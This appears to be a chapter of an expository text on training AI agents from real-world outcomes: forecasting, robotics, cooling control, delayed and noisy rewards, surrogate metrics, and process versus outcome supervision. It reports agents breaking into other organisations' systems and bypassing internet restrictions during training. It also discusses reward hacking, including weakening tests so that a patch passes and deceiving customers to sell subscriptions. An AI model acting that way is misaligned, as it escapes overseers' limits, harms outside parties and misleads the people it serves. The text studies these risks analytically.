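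An agent can practise prediction on past events it knows nothing about, without waiting for new ones to happen. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A contract's price serves as the traders' joint estimate of the event's probability. For each question, the researchers picked a random date before the scheduled close and gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date. The model saw the questions in chronological order and each one only once, because on a second pass it would already have learned the answer.

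Standard GRPO made the model overconfident. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, it described this as extremely unlikely and output a probability of exactly 0. It put 39.3% of all its forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale.

The researchers blame the division by the standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and out of four attempts, two report 0.9 and two report 1. If the event happens, their rewards are −0.01 and 0 respectively. If it doesn't, they are −0.81 and −1. The honest forecast of 0.9 scores slightly better on average, because its rare large gain outweighs its frequent small loss. But GRPO rescales both gaps to the same size, so the higher-scoring pair always receives an advantage of +1 and the lower-scoring pair −1. The exaggerated forecast scores higher nine times in ten, so its average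 advantage is +0.8. Without the division, the honest forecast has the higher average advantage, at +0.005 compared with −0.005.

When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish. They then added penalties for such text and for missing explanations, and the reward could also include a bonus for the quality of the explanation, so it no longer depended only on the outcome. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that forecasts near 0% or 100% probably show that a model has stopped searching and reasoning properly, and suggests remedies such as ending the training early.

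For the final models, the researchers mixed in about 100,000 questions that software had generated and answered without human labels. The test used 1,265 later Polymarket questions. Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies. If events that a model rates at 70% happen 60% of the time, the error for that group is 0.10.

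| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained with GRPO, without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with another method (ReMax), seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market. Only the version that combined seven forecasts was significantly more accurate than o1, so combining forecasts may account for part of that lead. The clearest gain over o1 was in calibration.

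In a simulation, the same version made a $52 profit on $433 of bets, compared with $39 for o1. The simulation assumed every bet could be placed at one cent above the last price. Nearly all the profit came from questions where the market price was between 40% and 60%. When the price strongly favored one outcome, the model did no better than chance at betting against it. Three of the five researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which owns the software that generated the extra questions.

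### A larger model with better research

Scott Jeen and Matthew Aitchison worked with the forecasting company Mantic on a larger version of this experiment, which they describe in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (March 2026). They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion parameters, on roughly 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a certain date. Language models generated the questions, and other agents researched each one before training began.

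The forecasting model used this research to describe several scenarios in which the event might happen. For the question "Will the United States attack Venezuela before 2026?", these might include a sudden strike and a slow escalation. The model gave each scenario a weight and a spread of possible dates. From these, a program calculated the chance that the event would happen before the deadline.

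The training used the Brier reward, again without dividing by the standard deviation. The team found it more stable than the log score, possibly because the Brier reward has a lower limit. Groups with identical rewards, which give GRPO no training signal, are also rare, because eight attempts at a forecast almost always produce slightly different probabilities.

Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 on questions from a 2025 tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus. Always answering 50% scores 0, and perfect foresight scores 100. The gain is equivalent to raising the typical probability the model gave to the true outcome from about 65% to 69%. The trained model scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model in the comparison. Without the research and the scenario tool, training added only 3 points instead of 7, and the model never reached the full system's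 score before training.

The trained model also made different mistakes from the general models. The best combination of five forecasts included two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. That makes it useful even though its lead over Gemini is small.

The training questions covered August 2024 to December 2025, while the test questions came from the second quarter of 2025. The model could have learned facts about the test period from training questions set later in the year. Turtel and colleagues avoided this risk by dating every test forecast after the last event in the training set. Thinking Machines says the test questions were unseen, but this doesn't rule out that kind of leak.

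In both experiments, the evidence was fixed before training, so the agents learned to weigh information but not to look for it.

### Asking tonight and scoring tomorrow

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs on a daily cycle. It includes the search in the training and uses events that haven't happened yet, so the answer can't leak.

The system collects possible events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions using rules and templates. A language model removes questions that nobody could settle from public evidence, that don't matter, or that aren't safe to publish. This leaves about 2,047 questions on average, and the system keeps 500, balancing the subjects and avoiding near-duplicates. At 20:00, the agent starts on these questions. It makes four attempts at each and has to search the web at least once before giving a probability. At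 20:30 the next day, programs written for each website fetch the answers. The system then calculates the Brier rewards, attaches them to the stored attempts and updates the weights with GRPO.

The researchers trained three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days. They saved a version of each model after each day, then tested all the versions on the same 500 questions on the same day. Accuracy generally rose over the eight days, while the Brier score and calibration error fell. The final versions also beat the original models in most subject areas, so the gains weren't limited to one kind of question. These models became better calibrated, whereas GRPO had made Turtel and colleagues' model overconfident. The training may have been too short for overconfidence to appear.

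All three agents also improved on a separate benchmark that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, which they had not practised. On some days they outscored GPT-5.4, which could search the web. But the benchmark has at most 50 questions a day, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 47.4 on 3 May 2026 to 21.7 two days later, so a higher score on a single day is weak evidence that an agent is better. The experiment also had no comparison group trained on questions whose answers were already known, so it doesn't show whether waiting for live questions to resolve is worthwhile.

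Over five days, the system could not retrieve answers to an average of 35.65% of questions when it looked for them, because a website was late or organizers had postponed or cancelled the event. It discarded those questions, which would leave about 320 of the 500 each day. An agent can't cause a question to be discarded, whereas Cursor's Composer could by issuing a broken command. But the remaining questions may still be unrepresentative. Suppose 150 of the 500 events happen and websites report all of them in time, but confirm in time only 170 of the 350 that don't happen. The agent would then train on questions where the answer is "yes" 47% of the time, although the true rate is 30%.

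A larger complication is that human judgement may have reached the agents' forecasts through their search results, even though nobody judged the forecasts themselves. The agents were free to read Polymarket and similar sites, whose prices pool the judgements of many people. On Turtel and colleagues' test, an agent that copied the market price would have scored 0.151, better than any of the trained models. Some of the improvement in *FutureWorld* could therefore come from learning to find and trust such prices. Han, Zhang and colleagues say that other forecasting agents have the same access and that its effect still needs study.

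Settling a question can also take judgement. A temperature is easy to look up, but whether the United States has "attacked" Venezuela depends on what counts as an attack. *FutureWorld* tries to remove such questions in advance, and *Future-as-Label* leaves the decision to a separate resolver with access to what happened after the forecast. If the resolver has to interpret an unclear question, it acts as a judge of the event, though not of the agent's reasoning.

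### Why forecasting is the easy case

A forecast rarely changes the event it predicts, so an agent usually can't raise its reward by influencing the outcome. The temperature in Dallas, for example, will be the same whatever the agent says. A widely read forecast that a bank will fail could start a run on the bank, but the forecasts in these experiments stayed inside the training systems.

One event can also supply rewards for any number of attempts. If four attempts give Dallas chances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, a single temperature reading is enough to score all four, and it would also score any other forecast. The customer who reported the apostrophe bug can't score four patches this way, because she installs only one and nobody observes what the other three would have done in her office.

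A single outcome can still mislead. If the true chance is 0.6 and the event doesn't happen, the lowest forecast earns the most reward, and training moves the agent in the wrong direction. These errors average out over many questions, and new questions are easy to get. But an agent that acts on the world has to produce each outcome separately, often with real equipment. It also faces longer delays and more doubt about what caused the result.

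### Robots that learn from their own attempts

Physical Intelligence, a robotics software company, trained a two-armed robot to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the model that controls the robot. The model turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. It first learned from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations on many kinds of robot, and then from demonstrations of each task.

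After that, the robot practised. A person labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and the reward followed from that label:

- −1 for each step before the last,
- 0 for the last step if the attempt succeeded,
- a large negative number for the last step if it failed.

A successful attempt therefore earns more the sooner it ends. From these records, a second model learned to estimate how many steps remained until success. This is a value function, and it lets the system score short stretches of an attempt:

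advantage = rewards during the stretch + value at the end − value at the start.

Suppose the model estimates that 60 steps remain, so the value is −60. Ten steps later it estimates that 40 remain. The advantage is −10 − 40 + 60 = +10, because the robot made 20 steps' worth of progress in ten. If the robot instead drops the shirt and the estimate rises to 80, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 60 = −30. Nobody has to rate the individual movements, because the scores come from how earlier attempts turned out.

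The system then marks each stretch in its records as positive if its advantage passes a threshold and negative otherwise, and trains the robot's model to reproduce the movements together with the marks. When the robot works, the system prompts the model for "positive" movements. This method can reuse demonstrations and attempts by older versions of the model, whereas GRPO needs fresh attempts from the current one. Reuse matters when each attempt takes minutes and occupies a robot. On a task with T-shirts and shorts, PPO and another established method, given the same data, produced far fewer folded items per hour.

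In some attempts, people also corrected the robot by remote control. The system always marked these corrections as positive, on the assumption that the operator knew better. Amin and colleagues say that corrections help with large mistakes but can't refine details such as overall speed, partly because taking over interrupts the robot.

Two of the experiments used no corrections during practice, so they show what the robot learned from its own labelled attempts. In the first, after two rounds of 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts, it folded 50% more items per hour. In the second, the researchers laid out a T-shirt in a position that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

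Box assembly was harder. Each round used 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. Output fell after the first round but rose to twice its starting level after the second. For making espresso and for a more varied laundry task, practice with the real robot more than doubled output per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. The company measured these results itself.

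The practice was slow compared with training in a software sandbox. If every attempt at the first laundry task had used the full 200 seconds allowed, one round would have taken about 17 hours of robot time. At 600 seconds each, the 960 box attempts would have taken 160 hours, not counting setup between attempts.

Real results improved the robot, but people still judged them. Raters assessed the quality of each finished attempt, and staff reset the scene afterwards. Because the raters saw the folded shirt, they were not prejudging it in Silver and Sutton's sense. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the system isn't fully autonomous and suggest automating the labels and resets. But if another model decided whether a shirt was properly folded, the robot could learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

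### Meters in place of raters

Unlike a laundry robot, a cooling system has instruments that can measure its performance without a human judge. An electricity meter records how much energy the system used, and thermometers show whether it kept the building within its temperature limits. DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane used reinforcement learning to control the cooling of two commercial facilities, and *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13%.

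A newer industrial case is the controller that Zhan, Zhu and colleagues trained for a working data centre in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed record of past actions and their measured results, so the agent can learn before it controls the equipment. This suits a data centre, where a bad experiment could cause overheating, but the record contains little information about actions that nobody has tried. Zhan and colleagues report that in 2,000 hours of live experiments, the controller cut the cooling system's energy use by 14–21% without breaking any safety or operating limits.

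*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a month-long trial of Ibex-RL, a home heating and cooling controller that kept learning while in use. Ibex-RL first imitated an existing controller, then used the latest measurements to update its model of the house and its cost function every 24 hours. It saved a significant amount of energy and behaved reasonably.

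The controller's estimates about the house were less convincing. One of them, the area through which sunshine warms the building, drifted below zero, as if sunshine cooled the house. Most were still changing when the trial ended. The researchers had not made the controller vary its actions to learn more, because they wanted to compare it with another controller under normal conditions. A controller that always heats the house in much the same way can't use its measurements to separate the effect of the heating from that of the sun. The energy savings are therefore good evidence that the controller worked, but weak evidence that the daily updates improved it.

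Measured results can also expose a policy that looked good only in simulation. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), a simulated plant's operating costs over 90 days were 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour under an agent's control, compared with 8.8 under fixed rules. The simulation had been calibrated to the real plant, but in a three-day test there, costs were 8.6 cents with the agent and 8.3 with the rules. The test was short, so weather or demand may explain part of the difference.

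### A quantum processor that learns from its errors

The laboratory case comes from Google. Quantum computers make frequent errors, so engineers store one unit of information across many physical components, called qubits, and repeatedly check them for signs of a fault. A program called a decoder then works out what to correct. The checks work well only if the control signals are precisely tuned, and the right settings drift over time, so engineers normally have to stop the computer to retune it.

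In *Reinforcement Learning Control of Quantum Error Correction* (2025), researchers at Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind used the error checks as a reward. Their agent controls more than a thousand settings, such as the frequency and strength of microwave pulses. In each round, it tries a batch of slightly different settings, counts how often the checks detect an error, and moves towards the settings with fewer detections. The policy is just a best guess for each setting and a range within which to experiment.

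The number of reported errors is a proxy. The researchers care about the logical error rate, which counts the errors that remain after correction, but they could not use it directly with so many settings. They predicted that, for small changes,

percentage change in logical errors ≈ (*d* + 1)/2 × percentage change in reported errors,

where *d* measures how much protection the error-correcting code provides. Measurements on the processor roughly agreed. With *d* = 5, a 1% fall in reported errors should mean a fall of about 3% in logical errors.

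The agent could game this proxy by choosing settings that stop the checks from detecting errors, which would also reduce the reports, so the researchers measured the logical error rate separately. After experts had tuned the processor as well as they could, the agent reduced logical errors by about another 20%. When the researchers deliberately made some settings drift, the logical error rate was on average 24% lower with the agent than with fixed settings, and 2.4 times as stable. Adjusting the decoder as well raised these figures to 31% and 3.5 times. The agent also restored good performance after the researchers scrambled the settings at random, so it did not depend entirely on the experts' starting point.

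Most settings the agent tries are worse than its best guess. This did no harm in the experiment, because each run was short and began with a freshly prepared quantum state. In a long calculation, trying these settings would add errors to a result that someone needs. The researchers used simulations to study whether the benefit would outweigh the added errors, but the demonstration on a real processor relied on resets, much as training in a sandbox does.

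### Which people remained

People set the objective in each of these systems. They chose the scoring rule for forecasts, the time limit for folding a shirt and the temperature limits for the servers. The other three roles varied from system to system.

| System | Who supplied the tasks and the world | Who judged the result | Who could be affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues' forecaster | Polymarket, plus software that generated questions | Nobody rated the forecasts, but a scorer checked the text | Nobody during training |
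| Mantic's forecaster | Language models wrote the questions | Nobody rated the forecasts | Nobody during training |
| *FutureWorld* | People chose the websites and rules, and a model filtered the questions | Programs looked up the answers | Nobody during training |
| π∗0.6 | Staff set up and reset real objects | Human raters | Staff and others near the robots |
| Data-centre cooling | An existing building and its past operation | Meters and sensors | The data centre's customers |
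| Home heating and cooling | An existing house | Meters and sensors | The residents |
| Quantum processor | Engineers built the processor and its error checks | The error checks | Nobody outside the laboratory |

The human judge was easiest to remove where an instrument or a public record already measured something close to the goal. Energy use and detected errors are recorded as numbers, but someone has to judge whether each shirt is "properly folded." Even a meter measures only part of what people want. A home controller could save energy by leaving the bedrooms cold, and its reward would reflect the residents' discomfort only if someone had decided to measure it.

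## Why is a real outcome hard to turn into a reward?

The company that sells the customer-list program may care less about any single patch than about whether people who try the program are paying for it ninety days later. The company's accounts record that outcome without anyone judging the agent. But the outcome comes late, varies a lot by chance and has many causes besides the agent. And the company can learn from it only by trying things on real customers.

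### Four updates a year

An agent that gets feedback every five hours, as in Cursor's cycle, can make about 1,750 successive updates in a year, while one that waits ninety days for feedback can make about four. If learning something takes ten updates, each building on the one before, the first agent needs about two days and the second needs two and a half years. Some results don't arrive even after the wait, as *FutureWorld* found with about a third of its daily questions.

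The company could run 10,000 copies of the agent at once. After ninety days it would have 10,000 results, enough to average out much of the noise and compare many different actions. But no copy could use the others' results until the next round.

Delayed feedback does little harm when the choices are simple. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options and sees how well each choice turns out. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that an agent making *T* choices needs feedback only about log *T* times, or about 14 times for a million choices. Feedback after every choice would reduce its losses by at most a constant factor. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) cites a result that about log log *T* rounds of feedback, or roughly 3 for a million choices, are enough for the best possible worst-case guarantee. Both theorems allow for a constant multiplier,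 so the real numbers may be several times higher. Even so, if the agent only has to choose which welcome message to show, running many trials in parallel makes up for most of the delay.

Running many copies of an agent at once helps less when the agent must master early steps before it can reach later ones. If no copy gets past a login screen, even 10,000 copies collect no data about what comes after it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that, for one class of multi-step problems, an agent needs a minimum number of successive deployments, even if each one collects a large batch of data.

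Careful design can still reduce the number of deployments. According to *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (2020), one standard algorithm changes the policy that collects its data at least half a million times while learning to control simulated bodies. The paper's own method needed only 5 to 10 deployments because it learns a model of the environment, which lets it get more out of each batch of data. If each deployment took ninety days, half a million would take more than 120,000 years, and ten would take about two and a half.

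The company could also start a new group of customers every day, so that results arrive daily after the first ninety days. It could then update the agent daily, but always with results from a version ninety updates old. Jackson and colleagues avoid such old data because it makes training harder and is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

### Why a small improvement takes 760,000 cases

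If 5.0% of trial customers subscribe with the old agent and 5.1% with the new one, the company needs a large test to notice. A common rule gives the number of customers for each version:

*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*)/δ².

Here *p* is the success rate, *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of a yes-or-no result, and δ is the difference to detect. The 16 comes from two conventional choices. The company accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and wants an 80% chance of noticing one that is. For this, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, which is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Solving for *n* gives a multiplier of 2 × 2.8², or about 16. In this case,

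*n* ≈ 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.001² = 760,000.

| Change in success rate | Cases needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 40,000 |
| 5% to 6% | 7,600 |
| 5.0% to 5.1% | 760,000 |
| 0.50% to 0.51% | About 8 million |

Every row except the second shows a relative improvement of 2%. *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (Unofficial Google Data Science, 2016) explains that the more an outcome varies relative to its average, the more observations it takes to detect a given percentage change. This makes purchases a noisier reward than clicks.

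Many small updates can improve an agent even if they are right only slightly more often than wrong, because their errors partly cancel. Training therefore doesn't require proof that each update helped. But with small batches the errors can easily outweigh the progress, and the company still needs a test of this size to find out whether the agent has improved.

One remedy is to ignore cases in which both versions would choose the same action. Jeunen (2026) observes in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* that these cases add noise to the comparison but provide no information about the difference between the versions. Suppose the old and new agents act identically with 90% of customers. The whole improvement must then come from the other 10%, where it is ten times as large, for example a rise from 5% to 6%. Detecting that rise takes 7,600 of these customers per version. Finding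 them takes 76,000 customers per version, a tenth of the original number.

Jeunen proves that weighting each result by how much the two versions differ never gives a noisier estimate than the standard comparison, and shows the gain in simulations. The method suits a shop that chooses among a fixed set of products, but it helps less with an agent that writes long replies, because two versions rarely produce the same text.

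### What would have happened otherwise?

A customer who subscribes after the agent fixes her export may have subscribed because of a discount, a helpful colleague or something the agent did a month earlier. The company never sees what she would have done if the agent had acted differently.

A randomized comparison avoids this problem by assigning customers to the two versions at random. Discounts and helpful colleagues are then about equally common in both groups, so a difference in subscriptions larger than chance would produce must come from the agent. The comparison measures the average effect of one version relative to the other. It doesn't identify which customers subscribed because of the agent, or which of its hundred commands mattered, so the credit assignment problem remains.

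Records of ordinary use are less reliable, because users choose which model to use. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) point out in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* that the difficulty of a software project may affect both which assistant a programmer chooses and whether the patch works. Suppose programmers give assistant A 80 hard jobs and 20 easy ones, and give B 20 hard jobs and 80 easy ones. A solves 40% of its hard jobs and 90% of its easy ones, while B solves 30% and 80%. A is ten percentage points better at both kinds of job, but A has 50 recorded successes and B has 70.

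Jin and Syrgkanis prove that a small randomized experiment, combined with a replay of each model on stored requests, is enough to compare the models fairly. The large set of ordinary records can make the estimate more precise but can't replace the experiment. Such experiments usually stay small because overriding people's choice of model disrupts their work. The proof covers only single replies, not long exchanges in which the user and the agent react to each other.

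Off-policy estimation tries to predict how a new policy would perform from the records of an old one. The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often:

estimated reward = average of [(new probability of the action / old probability of the action) × reward].

For example, suppose the old agent begins 20% of repairs with a question to the customer and 80% with an edit, while the new agent would begin 80% with a question and 20% with an edit. In 100 recorded repairs by the old agent, 12 of the 20 that began with a question succeeded, as did 32 of the 80 that began with an edit. The weights are 0.8/0.2 = 4 for questions and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for edits, so the estimated success rate for the new agent is (12 × 4 + 32 × 0.25)/100, or 56%. The old agent succeeded 44% of the time.

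The method needs the old agent to have tried both actions and recorded how likely it was to choose each. If the agent always edited immediately, the records contain no evidence about asking questions. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) lists this among the cases existing methods can't handle, along with very small samples and entirely new actions. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), the researchers had to use a model to reconstruct the old agent's probabilities. They had only 23 sessions and made no claim about long-term value.

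Long tasks cause a more basic problem, because the weights for successive steps multiply. If the new agent is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of the 100 steps in an attempt, that attempt gets a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. If it is 10% less likely, the weight is about 0.00003. A few attempts then determine the whole estimate. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem and proposed weighting the situations the agent visits instead of whole attempts.

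That remedy depends on the environment. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) showed that a policy very different from the old one can be evaluated if the same rules apply at every step and the current situation contains everything relevant to the next. If the rules change over time, the new policy has to stay close to the old one. A cooling system roughly fits the first case, but a customer relationship probably doesn't, because much of what matters is missing from the records.

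Researchers also fill the gaps with predictions. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a model on recorded attempts and uses it to simulate what a new agent would do and encounter. In *APRIL* (2025), language models predict the results of treatments missing from hospital records. These predictions improved the estimates, particularly when the old and new policies differed a lot. But predicting the result of an action nobody took means judging it without seeing its consequences, and real outcomes were supposed to replace that kind of judgement.

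### Experiments on real customers

To discover better actions, an agent has to try some that may turn out worse. If it experiments on 1% of its steps, about 63% of hundred-step tasks will contain at least one experiment (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Unlike a sandbox, a live system may have no way to undo a bad experiment.

Rare harms are especially hard to learn about. Suppose an action destroys a customer's data once in 10,000 uses. Running 30,000 trials would harm three customers on average, and would still leave a 5% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no data loss.

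*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that respecting safety limits can matter much more than maximizing reward, and that good simulators are rare in such settings. A follow-up study, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), notes that most large systems have plenty of records but "little to no tolerance for exploratory actions". This low tolerance also limits off-policy estimation, because the records seldom include anything except the system's usual actions.

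An agent can learn to reverse some kinds of harm. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), an agent learns a second policy for returning to its starting point while it learns the task. The second policy's value function also estimates whether a return is still possible, so the agent can avoid situations it couldn't get out of. As a result, a person had to reset the scene less often. This method works when actions can be undone, as when a robot puts a block back, but an agent can't withdraw an email that a customer has read.

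The safest approach is therefore to train the agent mostly on records and simulations, then give it a small share of real cases and allow only actions that someone can undo. Even this is safe only if the agent stays within its limits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI later paused some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic's models had also reached other organizations' systems during tests. The company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

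In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other tool-based training and testing of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

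These agents were supposed to be isolated, but an agent that learns from customers needs access to real systems to do its work, so its developer has to rely on narrow permissions and monitoring instead. Pauses also slow learning. A company that updates its agent every five hours would lose about 67 updates during a two-week pause.

### Predicting the slow outcome from early signs

A company that can't wait ninety days can try to predict the outcome from what happens in the first two weeks. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to do this with several early measurements, called surrogates. The surrogate index is

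expected long-term outcome, given the surrogates and the person's background.

The company first fits this prediction to past customers, for whom it knows both the early signs and the eventual outcome. It then randomly assigns new customers to the old or new agent, records their early signs, and compares the average predictions for the two groups. For example, past data might show that the chance of subscribing is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra day of use in the first two weeks and 1 point lower for each unresolved complaint. If the new agent adds 0.4 days of use and removes 0.1 unresolved complaints per customer, the average predicted chance of subscribing rises by 0.5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3 percentage points.

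Predicting the outcome from early signs gives the correct long-term effect under three assumptions. First, nothing may influence both which agent a customer gets and her outcome. Assigning agents at random ensures this. Second, the early signs must capture the agent's whole effect on the outcome, so that knowing which agent a customer had would not improve the prediction. This is called the surrogacy assumption. Third, the early signs must predict the outcome for new customers in the same way as they did for past ones.

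Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. In one location, Riverside, a randomized trial had followed 5,445 people for nine years and found that the programme raised their average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. They fitted an index to data on 13,725 people in three other locations and applied it to early results from Riverside.

| Results used | Effect on employment so far | Effect predicted by the index |
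|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| First 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| First 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| Full 9 years | 6.4 points | Not needed |

The early effect faded, so projecting the first 18 months forward would have overestimated the benefit by more than 80%. The index came close to the actual benefit using the same 18 months of data. It also reduced the standard error by 35%, which would otherwise take more than twice as many participants. But the researchers could tell that 18 months was long enough only because they had the nine-year results. They suggest building a library of indices that have passed this kind of test against long-term results.

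An agent trained on the index would again receive an intermediate reward. Like a value function, the index scores an early situation by the outcomes that usually follow it. Its weights therefore come from past outcomes rather than a reviewer's opinion, though people still choose which early signs to include.

There is some evidence that such a reward can work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index to train a policy for targeting customers, then compared it with policies trained on revenue. Policies trained on the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably improve on existing practice, but the policy trained on the index did better. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the index policy's results were similar to those of a policy trained on the true long-term outcome, although the comparison was too small to rule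 out a real difference.

Sigerson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Most participants thought that short-term and long-term effects are rarely opposite. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. In one exception, Facebook removed measures against clickbait and other low-quality content for some users, and their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years.

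Participants also described how people game such measures. If use after seven days has predicted use after sixty, a team can raise the early number by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but that number then no longer predicts the later one. The agent in the earlier example could similarly send daily reminders. If these added four days of use, the index would rise by two points even if nobody subscribed. The reminders break the surrogacy assumption because they annoy customers in a way that days of use don't capture. They also break the third assumption, since past customers opened the program because they needed it.

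A team might try this trick once, but training searches for anything that raises the index. Any proxy therefore needs testing under the pressure it will face, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the damage is worst when extremely large errors in the proxy are more common than extremely good results. The highest scores then come mostly from errors, and pushing the score further achieves nothing or makes the true result worse. If extremely good results are more common, the proxy remains useful.

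Adding more early signs makes gaming harder. For example, Athey and colleagues suggest that time spent on a seller's website would help expose a clickbait advertisement. But an agent may learn to raise that measure too. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, though even a few such experiments can show whether an index still works. A company could train on the index every day and keep following some customers of each version for the full ninety days. If the index rose while subscriptions didn't, the company would have to stop training and refit the index. But it would find this out three months late, after many more updates in the wrong direction.

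## Is it safer to reward judged steps or observed outcomes?

An agent that learns from real outcomes may get a good result in a way that nobody would have approved. A company that rewards its agent for selling subscriptions might discover after three months that the agent has been telling customers they will lose their files unless they subscribe. The company could instead have someone judge the agent's steps before the results come in, and base the reward on those judgements. Or it could keep rewarding results and correct the reward whenever the results turn out badly. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind argued for both approaches.

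### The case for supervising the process

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organization Ought argue for judging an AI system's steps rather than its outcomes. They place AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, people break a task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning in each. At the other end, training optimizes the whole system for its final result.

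One example is an AI adviser for business decisions. The outcome-based version learns from the returns on past trades, product launches and hiring decisions. The process-based version imitates decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who has examined them closely with the help of AI tools. A mixed version finds several options that look about equally good in advance, then uses predicted long-term results to choose among them.

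The post gives two reasons to prefer the process-based end, one of which is that some outcomes, such as the effects of a vaccine after several decades, arrive too late to learn from. If people can divide a long task into short steps that make sense on their own, they can demonstrate and judge those steps without waiting for the result. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

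The other reason to reward judged steps is safety. Developers can't list every side effect they would dislike, so they use proxies, which don't fully separate results that seem good from results that are good. Ought argues that if the easiest way to get a high score is to compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution, a capable enough system will eventually do that. If people understand the role of each part of a system, they have a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on its score.

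The post reports no experiments, and its argument depends on whether people can divide the important tasks into understandable steps. Stuhlmüller and Byun also expected strong pressure to reward outcomes, because training a whole system on one measure can almost always improve that measure. DeepSeek's decision to train R1-Zero on final answers, without scoring its reasoning, is an example.

### How MONA limits what the agent learns to plan

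*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a training method and tested it. The paper distinguishes reward hacks that take a single step from those that need at least two steps working together. Suppose an agent has to write tests for the apostrophe bug and then a patch that passes them. Writing tests that are too easy earns no reward by itself, but it lets a careless patch earn full reward.

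MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. For each step, it works as follows:

1. The agent takes the step, such as writing the tests.
2. An overseer, which can be a person or a model, judges how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next.
3. Training uses this approval, together with any immediate reward, to make the step more or less likely.
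4. The agent takes its next step. The reward for that step doesn't flow back to earlier ones.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action at step *t* that maximizes the expected value of

*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

where *r*ₜ is the reward for step *t* and γ is the discount factor. With MONA, it learns to maximize only

*r*ₜ + *f*ₜ,

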